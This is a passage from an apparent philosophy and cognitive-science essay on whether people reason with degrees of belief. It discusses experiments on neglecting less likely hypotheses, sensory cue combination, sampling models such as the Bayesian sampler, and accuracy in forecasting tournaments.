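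Two earlier experiments in the same paper make a better case. Participants learned that one kind of snail kills both the sculpin fish and the crayfish in a lake, while two other kinds kill one species each. When told that both species had disappeared from a lake, most people preferred the explanation with a single kind of snail. In the second experiment, those who did gave it a probability of 66% on average and the two-snail explanation 34%. They then estimated the chance of bacteria. Changing the word linking the single snail to bacteria from "occasionally" to "usually" raised their estimates by 10 points. The same change for the pair should have raised them by about 5 points but lowered them by 1. In the first experiment, where people only had to choose an explanation, the change for the single snail raised estimates by 21 points and the change for the pair lowered them by 2.

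Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, report eight studies with the same general result. The researchers made one hypothesis more plausible than another, for example by making it simpler, making it fit the evidence better or stating the probabilities. Participants agreed that the less plausible hypothesis could be true but ignored it when making predictions. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because people find it hard to simulate more than one hypothetical world.

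The answers with figures look almost Bayesian on average. Changing the figure for Juga snails moved them by 30 points and changing it for Scuta snails moved them by 14, a ratio not far from 65 to 35. But an average like this could come from a mixture of people who ignored the Scuta snails and people who gave both kinds equal weight. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* reports evidence of equal weighting. In one experiment, 56% of people chose the option that combined two categories when real uncertainty made it the right choice, but 24% also chose it when there was little uncertainty and it was wrong, apparently because they were averaging whatever numbers they saw. Subtracting the 24% from the 56% suggests that only about 32% weighed the categories appropriately.

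### Catching an object and saying where it will go

People who neglect an alternative when they answer in words may take it into account when they act. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Category-Based Induction*, had people predict how an object would move when they couldn't be sure of its category. Some predicted by trying to catch the object, and others by answering in words. The catchers combined information from the possible categories as Bayesian models predict, but those who answered in words did not. The same difference appeared when each person did both tasks.

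One explanation might be that people who learn named categories feel they have to pick one. In a fourth experiment, Chen and colleagues therefore let people learn the categories without mentioning the categories to them, but people's verbal predictions still failed to combine the possibilities. A related study by the same three psychologists, *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction*, measured predictions by eye movements and found that people did combine the categories.

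The content of the problem also matters. In *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (Zhu and Murphy, 2013), people read short stories about something that probably belonged to one category but might belong to another. They took the less likely category into account when it was dangerous, but not when it was neutral.

### Does neglect rule out credences?

These experiments support the first step of Ballarini's argument, which is only about what people tend to do. But about a quarter of people regularly use both categories, and far more do so when they rate all the possibilities first. A tendency with so many exceptions can't by itself establish her conclusion that credences take no part in deliberate reasoning.

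Ballarini could answer that these exceptions support her view. A person who writes "Cyrus, 35%" has a belief about a probability that she can use as a premise, and so did the people who were given percentages for the snails. If people reasoning deliberately take account of an alternative mainly when somebody has stated its probability, that is roughly what we would expect on her view. The effect of danger fits less well, because a threat makes people notice a possibility without giving them its probability.

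The bigger difficulty is that the neglect also counts against the idea that people reason with beliefs about probabilities. People in the standard drawing task say the square is 65% likely to be Federico's, so they presumably believe it. If they used that belief as a premise, they should go on to consider the other 35%. Instead, they seem to reason from the simpler premise that Federico drew the square. Johnson and colleagues describe people as rounding the likelier possibility up to certainty, which is closer to Ross and Schroeder's account of outright belief than to reasoning with beliefs about probabilities.

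Perhaps people reason from only one possibility but remain uncertain about it. They might think, "It's probably Federico's, and most of his squares are this colour, so it's probably this colour." One could test this by giving Cyrus's squares the same mix of colours as Federico's and varying only how many Cyrus drew. Four sevenths of each person's squares would then have the more common colour, so a full weighted sum would always give 57%, and so would treating the new square as certainly Federico's. But people who let their doubt about who drew the square lower their confidence in its colour should become less confident as Cyrus drew more squares, because they would be less sure that the new one was Federico's. That result would support Ballarini's third step much more directly than neglect does.

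The second step is doubtful too. People could have credences in both possibilities, and use them, but be unable to carry out the whole calculation. Maloney and Zhang's participants aimed badly when they faced two penalty areas of different value, though they had already shown that they could allow for their own inaccuracy. The drawing task similarly requires people to consider each child in turn, remember the results and combine them. If they ignore the less likely child because this is too much work, they may have used a credence to choose which child to ignore. In Murphy and colleagues' comparison, people picked the likelier child 97% of the time, but they could have done this by counting squares, so the result doesn't prove that a credence was involved.

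All these tasks also ask for a prediction that depends on some other unknown fact, such as who drew the square. A lot of deliberate reasoning is simpler. Waltraud chose Saturday because she thought Hinz was more likely to be free then, and she didn't need to work out what would follow from each possibility and weigh the results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people rarely combine several credences in a deliberate prediction, but not that a single credence can never influence a deliberate choice.

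In 2015 Aaron Norby raised a more radical doubt, whether people have stored credences at all. How confident someone appears can vary with how the question is worded and what has just come to mind, so there may be no settled degree of belief. The drawing experiments offer a milder example, since people who gave Federico nearly the same probability then treated it very differently depending on which questions they had answered. But a credence needn't be a stored number. The doctor who recalls ten similar patients builds her confidence afresh, and it can still do inferential work if she builds it in much the same way each time. Norby's doubt is serious if confidence built this way changes so much from one question to the next that nothing stable carries over to new tasks, because it would then fail the third test.

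In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) proposes that credences are rational when people base them on reasoning that follows plausible rules. More recently, he and Ray Buchanan have argued that to have a credence is to believe something about a probability. If they are right, Ballarini's contrast between credences and beliefs about probabilities disappears, and evidence that people reason with such beliefs is evidence that they reason with credences.

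### What would the belief be about?

The difficulty for this view is saying what kind of probability such beliefs are about. David Christensen discussed the problem in 2004, and Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, explains it with an example from Jason Konek. Amy is 50% confident that her package has been delivered. She can't believe that there is a 50% physical chance of this, because she knows the delivery either has happened or hasn't. She also doesn't seem to believe anything about how often packages arrive in similar circumstances, since she is thinking about this package. If "probability" means her own degree of confidence, the account is circular, because it explains her credence as a belief about her credence. As Patrick Maher pointed out in 1986, it would also have the wrong subject, because such a belief is about the person's own mind, whereas a credence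 like Amy's is about the world.

Lennertz defends a different candidate, evidential probability, which is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. On his view, every credence is a thought about evidential probability, so Amy's credence of 0.5 is the thought that delivery is 50% probable on the evidence. The view is attractive partly because it could explain why credences should obey the probability axioms. A person who is 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it won't would have contradictory thoughts. Lennertz acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete until someone shows that our ordinary notion of evidential support obeys the axioms.

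The view also easily accounts for complicated thoughts involving probabilities. Amy may think that if her mailman is at least twice as likely to be back from vacation as the post office is to have lost her package, then the package is 50% likely to have arrived. If the probabilities are part of what she thinks, this is just a complicated thought. Otherwise, it seems, we would need a new kind of attitude for it, and another for every further complication.

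Konek used Amy's package to argue against this view. In Lennertz's version, the package has been delivered if and only if a certain enormous prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, ends in 1 or 3. Amy knows that a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which, so she is 50% confident that the package has arrived. She also knows that her evidence settles the matter, because the answer follows from arithmetic she understands. The evidential probability must therefore be 0 or 1, and she knows it isn't 50%. Yet her credence is 0.5. (The number ends in 1, so the package is there.)

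Lennertz replies that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% for the purpose at hand, without believing it, as an engineer might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. He compares her with Zelda, who calculates a restaurant tip several times and keeps getting either $45 or $55. She is short of time, so she accepts $50, though she is sure it is wrong. Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is itself a credence or only makes her behave as if she had one.

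This explains how Amy can act sensibly, but it doesn't seem to explain why she accepts 50% rather than some other figure. If the package had been delivered unless the number ended in 9, she would presumably accept 75%. The natural explanation is that she is equally confident in each of the four possible digits, and that confidence looks like a set of credences she had before she accepted anything. Lennertz could say that she had also accepted 25% for each digit, but then we would need to know why she accepted those figures.

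In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that only a norm connects a person's confidence with her view of the evidence. Perhaps she ought to be as confident as she thinks the evidence warrants, but we can understand someone who isn't. A mother might be almost sure that her missing son is alive, and bet on it, while admitting that the evidence points the other way. This description would make no sense if her credence were simply a belief about what the evidence supports.

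Schwarz thinks Buchanan and Dogramaci's version could avoid the problem if it dropped the reference to evidence. The claim that rain is 70% probable would then be true or false only relative to some assignment of probabilities. But he doubts that this would reduce credences to ordinary beliefs. An ordinary belief represents the world as a certain way, and a belief of this kind wouldn't, so we might have to use credence to explain what it is to hold one. He also points out that the numbers are a convention. We could measure confidence from 0 to 100 without changing anyone's state of mind, which is hard to understand if a credence is a belief about a particular number.

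Sarah Moss (2018) agrees that credences are beliefs but gives them a different kind of content. The belief that it is raining rules out every possible world in which it is dry. A credence of 0.7 in rain, as Moss understands it, rules out every way of spreading probability over the worlds that doesn't give rain 0.7. Because a credence isn't a belief about some fact, such as a frequency or the strength of the evidence, Amy can be 50% confident without being wrong about what her evidence supports. On this view, the pencil calculation at the start may have used credences after all. The woman could have written the same words, "the match is 48% likely to be in New York", to express her credence or to report that 48% of past matches were held there.

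### Children and animals

Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, argues that beliefs about probabilities can't replace credences, because credences explain the actions of young children and animals. A dog whose ball is usually in the kitchen and sometimes in the hall may search the kitchen first, then give up after a while and try the hall. The dog seems more confident that the ball is in the kitchen than in the hall, but it probably lacks the concept of probability. If believing that the ball is 70% likely to be in the kitchen requires that concept, the dog has a degree of confidence without a belief about a probability.

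The argument depends on how much a belief about probability requires. Jackson and Andrew Moon later defended the view that credences are beliefs about probability and replied to this objection. One possible reply is that the dog can represent one place as likelier than another without having our concept of probability, just as it can represent one bowl as fuller than another without having numbers. Alternatively, the dog may have no degrees of confidence and may only have learned a routine that starts in the kitchen. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change how often the ball is in each room, or how far away the rooms are, and see whether the dog adjusts its search without retraining.

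The catching experiment provides some evidence from adults, who do have the concept of probability. If the same beliefs about probabilities had guided people's catches and their verbal predictions in the same way, the two should have agreed. But when catching, people took account of possibilities that they left out of their predictions. This suggests that people have graded information that can guide what they do even when they don't use it in deliberate reasoning.

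## Sampling and unconscious uses of uncertainty

A person who catches a ball probably has no number in mind for how sure she is of its path, but her uncertainty may still affect where she puts her hand. Psychologists test for such effects by making a person's information more or less reliable and checking whether her responses change by the right amount. Some also propose that people make judgements under uncertainty by recalling or imagining a few cases, without representing probabilities.

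### Combining sight and touch

Suppose you look at a small ridge while holding it between finger and thumb. It looks 56 mm high but feels 51 mm high. If the two senses err independently, neither is off on average and their errors follow a bell curve, the most precise estimate is a weighted average in which the more reliable sense counts for more. Writing σ for the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a sense's errors, the weight on sight is

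w = (1/σ_sight²) / (1/σ_sight² + 1/σ_touch²)

and touch gets the rest. If σ is 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch, sight gets (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 mm. If fog raises σ for sight to 8 mm, sight gets only 0.2 and the estimate falls to 52 mm.

The combined estimate also implies a degree of confidence in any claim about the ridge's height. In clear air you should be about 87% confident that the ridge is taller than 53 mm, but only about 39% confident in the fog.

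*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* cites an experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks as evidence that people come close to this ideal. Participants saw a ridge in a mirror and felt it through motorized devices on the finger and thumb, so the experimenters could make the two senses disagree by up to 6 mm. People could detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch alone. They could detect 4% by sight alone when the image was clear, but needed 20% with the most visual noise. According to the formula, the weight on sight should therefore have fallen from about 0.82 to 0.15, and people's actual weights were close to those predicted. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have set the weights within the one second that they saw the ridge.

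The brain could do this without calculating any weights. Suppose one group of neurons responds most strongly to the heights that sight suggests, and another to the heights that touch suggests. If the brain multiplied the two patterns of activity, height by height, the product would peak at the weighted average. In the example, multiplying a bell curve centred on 56 with a σ of 2 by one centred on 51 with a σ of 4 gives a curve that peaks at 55. The weight of 0.8 appears only in the theorist's description, but widening the first curve would still move the peak towards 51.

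Two simpler rules would also give plausible answers. Relying only on the better sense gives 56 mm, and taking a plain average gives 53.5 mm. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, compared these rules with reliability weighting in people who judged the size of a disk held edge-on between thumb and index finger. They had two cues to its size, the distance between their fingers and the way the disk's curved edge dented their skin. People again combined the cues as reliability weighting, the optimal rule, predicts.

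Uncertainty also affects how much people rely on past experience. In Körding and Wolpert's *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor showed the hand's position, shifted sideways by a distance that varied between trials and averaged 1 cm. Partway through the reach, people glimpsed the cursor, sometimes clearly and sometimes as a blur. The blurrier the glimpse, the more they corrected for the average shift rather than the one they had just seen. They found out how far they had missed the target only after clear glimpses, so they couldn't have learned a separate response to blurred ones by trial and error. This is a modest success on the transfer test, though the participants who searched for an octopus showed that such transfer can be far from complete.

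People can also use their uncertainty when they misjudge it. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) reports that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is, which leads them to give sounds too much weight. Similarly, someone who wrongly thought her touch was as precise as her sight would give each half the weight. Her answer would be less accurate, but it would still depend on how reliable she took her senses to be.

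People also use information about their uncertainty for tasks other than combining cues. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009), in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, gave people pairs of noisy images and let them choose which one to judge. They could perform better by choosing the less uncertain image, and they chose well, so they could use their uncertainty to decide which problem to tackle as well as to solve it. Keshvari, van den Berg and Ma (2012), in *Probabilistic Computation in Human Perception under Variability in Encoding Precision*, found that people trying to detect a change in orientation took account of how precisely they had seen each item on each trial. This precision varied even when the experimenters hadn't changed the images' reliability, so people weren't just responding to a visible sign such as blur.

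### Uncertainty in brain activity

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain represents this uncertainty. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) describes a 2006 theory by Ma and colleagues in which a population of neurons can encode a whole probability distribution at once, and the variability of their responses is part of the code. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes instead that each momentary pattern of activity is a sample, a single possibility drawn from the distribution. On this theory, a person is uncertain when the patterns vary a lot.

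Recordings from macaque monkeys give some support to the idea that variability in neural responses represents uncertainty. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, showed the same images repeatedly and found that neurons in two early visual areas amplify their input by varying amounts. The size of this variation depends on how uncertain the stimulus is, largely regardless of the source of the uncertainty. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, compared recordings from the earlier of these two areas with the statistics of natural images, and argued that the variability matches what sampling would produce.

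Researchers estimate people's uncertainty from brain scans. A program learns which patterns of activity go with which images, then works out how probable each possible image is given a new pattern. The review *Social learning across adolescence* reports that the uncertainty decoded this way correlates with how much people's choices vary and how confident they say they are. In *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, people watched dots move in one direction, and the distribution decoded from their visual cortex had two peaks, one at that direction and one at its opposite.

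A scientist who can read uncertainty from brain activity hasn't yet shown that the brain uses it. A blurred image will produce ambiguous activity, and the answers based on that activity will vary, even if nothing in the brain registers the ambiguity. The correlation with confidence is better evidence, but confidence could be a by-product that has no effect on the choice.

Serial dependence offers a sharper test. *Probabilistic Representation in Human Visual Cortex Reflects Uncertainty in Serial Decisions* (Machado De Azevedo Neto, 2020) explains that what people report seeing is drawn towards the last thing they saw. One theory is that they weigh the past against the present according to the uncertainty of each. If so, the pull should be stronger when activity in the visual cortex indicates that the present image is uncertain. Noise alone would scatter people's answers without pulling them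 towards the previous image. To meet the first test fully, though, an experimenter would have to change the uncertainty in the brain while leaving the best estimate as it was.

### Choosing among several options

Even when the senses carry a full distribution, much of it may be lost before a person makes a deliberate decision. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) showed people 49 coloured circles for half a second and asked which of four colours was the most common. That colour had 16 circles, and the others had 11 each. In some blocks people could choose any of the four colours, while in others they were given two options, one of them correct, only after the circles had vanished.

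Suppose the correct answer is white, but blue produces the strongest response in a person's visual system. She then has to choose between white and green. If she kept her responses to all the colours, she can ignore blue and will usually pick white, because white is likely to have produced a stronger response than green. If she kept only the strongest response, she has to guess.

Yeon and Rahnev used people's accuracy with all the options to predict their accuracy in the restricted task. They made one prediction assuming that people kept every response, then another assuming that people kept only the strongest. They repeated this with six symbols and with dots moving in three directions. In another version, people who chose the wrong symbol sometimes got a second guess.

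| Task | Actual accuracy | Predicted if people keep every response | Predicted if they keep only the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, choice of two | 78% | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Six symbols, choice of two | 71.6% | 77.5% | 70.1% |
| Six symbols, second guess | 29.6% | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Three directions, choice of two | 83.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% |

The last column is closer to the actual accuracy in every row. The 33.3% in the third row assumes that people name a symbol they remember seeing somewhere in the display. If they guessed at random among the other five, they would be right 20% of the time.

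This resembles the neglect of alternatives in the drawing and snail experiments, but it may arise earlier, since people had lost information before they could neglect it. Yeon and Rahnev argue that people must keep some indication of how strong the response was as well as a best guess, because otherwise they couldn't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. People may therefore keep one degree of confidence where an ideal reasoner would have four or six. Yeon and Rahnev also allow that automatic processes, such as those that combine the senses, may use the full distribution.

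*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* offers another explanation of why people seem to handle uncertainty better in perception than in thought. It proposes that they allow for noise in their senses but overlook the noise they add when they combine several pieces of information. Showing people the uncertainty may not help. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people saw a graph of how widely a movement would scatter and had to place it near a penalty boundary. Their placements were no better, even though they could see all the information they needed and didn't have to remember it. Their difficulty seems to have been in combining the probabilities with the rewards.

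### Deciding from a few cases

A reasoner can use a distribution without calculating with it if she can draw cases from it. Suppose you can drive to the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and the bridge is quicker on 70% of days like this one. If you know this, your best choice is always the bridge, and you will be right 70% of the time. If you instead imagine one such day and take whichever route was quicker, you will take the bridge 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If you imagine three days and go with the majority, you will take the bridge about 78% of the time and be right 61% of the time.

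People often choose each option about as frequently as it is correct, which is called probability matching. Most of the 110 participants in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* did this when locating sights and sounds.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar pattern in more complicated judgements. In one experiment, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted some new ones. The proportion of people who put a new object in a given category almost perfectly matched the probability an ideal Bayesian would assign after weighing every possible sorting rule. But each person's answers looked as if she had adopted only one rule or a few, with more people adopting the more probable rules.

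In another experiment, people heard that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and predicted its total baking time. The median answer was close to the Bayesian one, and the answers varied about as much as real baking times do.

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei objected in 2008 that such results can arise even if no individual does anything Bayesian. If each person remembers the baking times of only two cakes, the guesses of a large group will together reproduce the whole distribution, though nobody in the group knows it. This is a serious worry, because the degrees of belief would then belong to the crowd. Vul and colleagues help to answer it by citing evidence that when one person guesses the same quantity more than once, the errors in her guesses are independent, as they would be if she drew each guess afresh from a distribution of her own. Someone who knew only two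 cases would keep returning to them, so her errors would not be independent.

### When one case is enough

Vul and colleagues mainly argue that using very few samples can be the best policy for someone with limited time. Their argument is an example of resource-rational analysis, in which researchers work out how a reasoner should use limited time or computing power and compare people with that standard.

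Most of the gain in accuracy from sampling comes from the first sample. If you face many two-way choices, and the probability that the first option is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, you will be right 50% of the time by guessing at random. One sample raises this to about 67%, three raise it to 70%, and knowing the exact probability raises it only to 75%.

Suppose you win $1 for each right answer and lose $1 for each wrong one. It takes you five seconds to act on a decision and one second to draw a sample by imagining a case. With one sample per decision, you make ten decisions a minute and gain about $3.33. With three samples, you make seven and a half and gain $3.00. With eleven, you make fewer than four, and you would gain less than $1.90 even if you then knew the exact probability. Vul and colleagues calculate that with these payoffs one sample is best whenever acting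 takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong answers lose you nothing and drawing a sample takes as long as acting, it is better to guess immediately without sampling.

The argument shows that one sample can be a good policy, but people might match probabilities for other reasons, such as looking for a pattern in a random sequence. Vul and colleagues therefore tested a further prediction, that people should draw more samples when more is at stake. They used people's choices in 25 earlier experiments on probability matching to estimate how many samples people seemed to draw. The estimates rose with the amount of money people could gain by choosing better (correlation 0.61). That fits the theory, but the estimates assume that people sample, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

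The doctor who recalled a single patient did not consider how deadly the infection was. If she recalls more patients when it is deadlier, she becomes somewhat sensitive to the stakes again. But a few samples are a poor guide to rare disasters. If 1% of patients have a fatal allergy to a drug, ten recalled patients will include no one with the allergy about 90% of the time. Approximation is also still hard. Vul and colleagues assume that a person can draw cases from the correct distribution, but in some networks that may take as long as exact inference.

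### The Bayesian sampler

Drawing cases is enough to make a choice, but people can also say how probable something is. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) ask how people turn a handful of cases into a number. If people just reported the proportion, someone who recalled a single throw at a coconut shy, in which she hit the coconut, would have to say that she was certain to hit it again.

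Zhu and colleagues propose that people moderate the proportion by treating it as evidence about an unknown probability. If S of the N cases that come to mind are of the relevant kind, they report

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β reflects what they expected before any cases came to mind. A β of 1 means they considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and it has the same effect as adding one imaginary case of each kind. The woman at the coconut shy would then say two thirds. A doctor who recalls ten patients, two of them infected, would say 3/12, or 25%, and if none were infected she would say 1/12 instead of zero.

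On average, the formula pulls answers towards 50%. If N is 10 and β is 1, a doctor whose memory yields infected patients 20% of the time will report 25% on average, and one whose memory yields them 90% of the time will report 83%. Psychologists have often observed this pull, which they call conservatism and usually treat as a bias. Zhu and colleagues argue that it makes answers based on a few cases more accurate on average.

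The price is incoherence. Recall the doctor who thinks an illness is viral, bacterial or neither, and suppose that these possibilities come to her mind 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If she draws ten cases for each question, her average answers will be 50%, 33% and 25%, which add up to 108%. (A possibility and its negation still add up to 100% on average, because the formula raises one as much as it lowers the other.)

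The same pull can explain why people sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone (the conjunction fallacy). Suppose 10% of days are icy and 8% are both icy and frosty. If a person recalls ten days to estimate the first figure, she will answer about 17% on average. If checking for two conditions is harder and she recalls only five days to estimate the second, she will answer 20% on average.

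### A prior or noisy counting?

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained many of these biases more simply. In their theory, people do report the proportion, but they misread some of the cases as they count. If each case has a probability d of being misread, and the event really occurs in a proportion P of the cases in memory, the average answer will be (1 − 2d) × P + d, which is also pulled towards 50%. When d equals β/(N + 2β), or 1/12 in the doctor's case, the two theories predict the same average answers to simple questions, and their predictions can also match for "and" and "or" questions.

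The two theories differ about conditional questions, such as how likely a frosty day is to be icy. Zhu and colleagues assume that people recall only frosty days and apply the usual formula to them. Costello and Watts assume that people recall days of all kinds, pick out the frosty ones and count how many were icy, and that they can misread either feature. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the correct answer is 80%. With the same numbers as before, the Bayesian sampler predicts an average answer of 75%. Noisy counting predicts about 46%, because frosty days are so rare that nearly half the days a person counts as frosty would be non-frosty days she had misread.

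Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about icy and frosty days in England, and about days with "normal" and "typical" weather. They combined each student's answers into sums that should equal zero if probability theory held, and average zero if people counted noisily. The Bayesian sampler predicts that four of these sums will be positive for strongly related rare events and negative for strongly related common ones. Seven of the eight sums for the two pairs differed from zero in the predicted direction. The Bayesian sampler best fit the average answers of 40 students, while noisy counting best fit those of 18 and the plain proportion those of one.

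The other evidence is less clear. With 84 other students and less closely related weather, such as cold and rainy days, the sums were near zero, which is consistent with both theories. The Bayesian sampler still fitted the average answers of 52 students best. But when Zhu and colleagues looked at the spread of individual answers, the Bayesian sampler did better only if people used at most about 17 samples. If they could use 24 or more, noisy counting fitted more of this second group.

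Zhu and colleagues also point out that someone who recalled only frosty days and then counted them noisily would give the same average answers as their model. The experiment therefore mainly tested how people pick the cases for a conditional question. It can't show whether people hedge because they have a prior or because they miscount. On either theory, however, a person's answer depends on how often cases of each kind come to mind.

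### What is the degree of belief in a sampler?

Zhu and colleagues say that the brain can carry out Bayesian inference without representing probabilities or calculating with them. Even if they are right, people who sample may still have degrees of belief to reason with. A sampler tends to produce some cases more often than others. This tendency is the best candidate for a credence, and it can pass all four tests for inferential work.

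The particular cases that come to mind are a worse candidate for the doctor's credence. They directly affect her decision, but four of the ten patients she recalls may happen to be infected on a day when her view of the risk hasn't changed. The counting procedure isn't a credence either, since a doctor who expected many infections and one who expected few could both follow it. They differ in how readily infected patients come to mind, and this lasting tendency affects a particular conclusion through the cases they recall.

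The doctor's credence can explain her decisions if the contents of her memory fix how often she recalls infected patients. A critic could object that she only behaves as if she had a credence of 0.2, and that "20%" is our summary of her recollections. But a tendency can be more than a summary of its results. If a fifth of the marbles in a jar are red, that proportion explains why about a fifth of the draws are red, and we could change it before the next draw. The contents of the doctor's memory could explain her recollections in the same way.

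The critic has a stronger case if the tendency changes with the question. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", or how many had "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for "ing" because those words come to mind more easily, even though every one of them has "n" as its sixth letter. People also judge the probability that someone is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" differently from the probability that she is a lawyer. If each wording brings different cases to mind, there may be no single tendency that amounts to how confident the person is. A sampler therefore has a credence only to the extent that different questions about the same thing bring similar cases to mind.

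Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, try to explain choices, estimates, probability judgements, confidence and response times by a single sampling process. Such a process would be the kind of common source that a credence needs to be, but it wouldn't ensure that the probability a person states reflects what led to her choice. People commit the conjunction fallacy more often when they choose which of two things is more likely than when they estimate each probability, and one explanation in *The Bayesian Sampler* is that they draw new cases for each task. A doctor might decide on treatment after recalling three patients, then recall ten others when a colleague asks how likely the infection is. Her estimate would come from the same memory as her decision, but it would be based on patients who played no part in that decision.

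## Explicit probabilities in human forecasting

A doctor who searches her memory again for each question has no fixed figure to return to. If she writes down "20%", she can compare it with tomorrow's estimate, use it in a calculation or show it to a colleague who disagrees. Written probabilities may therefore help people to reason as well as to report what they think. In the drawing task described earlier, people who wrote down a probability for every child took the less likely one into account far more often, which gives this idea some support.

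Forecasting tournaments provide much more data. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who estimated the probability of each event as a percentage and could change their estimates whenever they liked. At the end of each year the project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters".

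### What rounding loses

US intelligence analysts usually express uncertainty in words. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much information such wording loses, using 888,328 forecasts from the tournament, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

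They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With three ranges, corresponding to low, moderate and high confidence, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. With two ranges, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, which is about as much as a phrase like "we judge that" conveys.

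The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

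For the superforecasters, the official phrases do better than seven equal ranges because the phrases at the ends of the scale cover narrow ranges, such as 95–99% for "almost certain".

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original scores were very good. If one of them gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to 25% raises her score from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times worse but still better than the average forecaster's 0.153. However, rounding to seven equal ranges made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale, including the middle. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability.

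Fine distinctions between probabilities therefore carry information, at least when good forecasters make them. But this doesn't show that forecasters used the numbers in their reasoning. Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts after people had made them, so the rounding couldn't affect how anyone had thought. A forecaster may have judged each question by feel and then picked a percentage to match, and rounding her answers would still lose information. Everyone in the study also answered in numbers, so there was no comparison group that reasoned in words.

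Other people can still reason from a forecast, as they can from the insurance clerk's figure. Kennedy might have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%", regardless of how the Joint Chiefs had arrived at that number.

### Small steps

If forecasters use their written probabilities in later reasoning, the way they revise those probabilities should reflect it. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the project's forecasters, who worked without seeing each other's estimates. On average they made two forecasts per question and changed a forecast by 20 percentage points when they revised it. Those who made frequent, small changes were the most accurate. To guard against coincidence, the researchers measured revision habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and typically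 changed them by 11 points.

Small updates suggest that a forecaster starts from her old figure and adjusts it, as when she moves from 30% to 34% after reading a minor piece of news. But she might also have reached 34% by ignoring the old figure and judging the whole question again, because most of her evidence would be the same as before.

Small changes were also mainly a sign of accurate first forecasts, which left less to correct. People who updated frequently had no such advantage at first, but became more accurate over time. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with changes 30% smaller, the final forecasts scored up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%. Advice to make smaller changes would therefore probably have made forecasts less accurate.

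### Do forecasts move too much?

A sharper test uses the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes of credence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (working paper 2019, journal version 2021), Augenblick and Rabin use this property to show that a Bayesian's average movement in credence must equal her average fall in uncertainty. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in her credence, and uncertainty at any moment by p(1 − p), where p is her credence, so that uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%.

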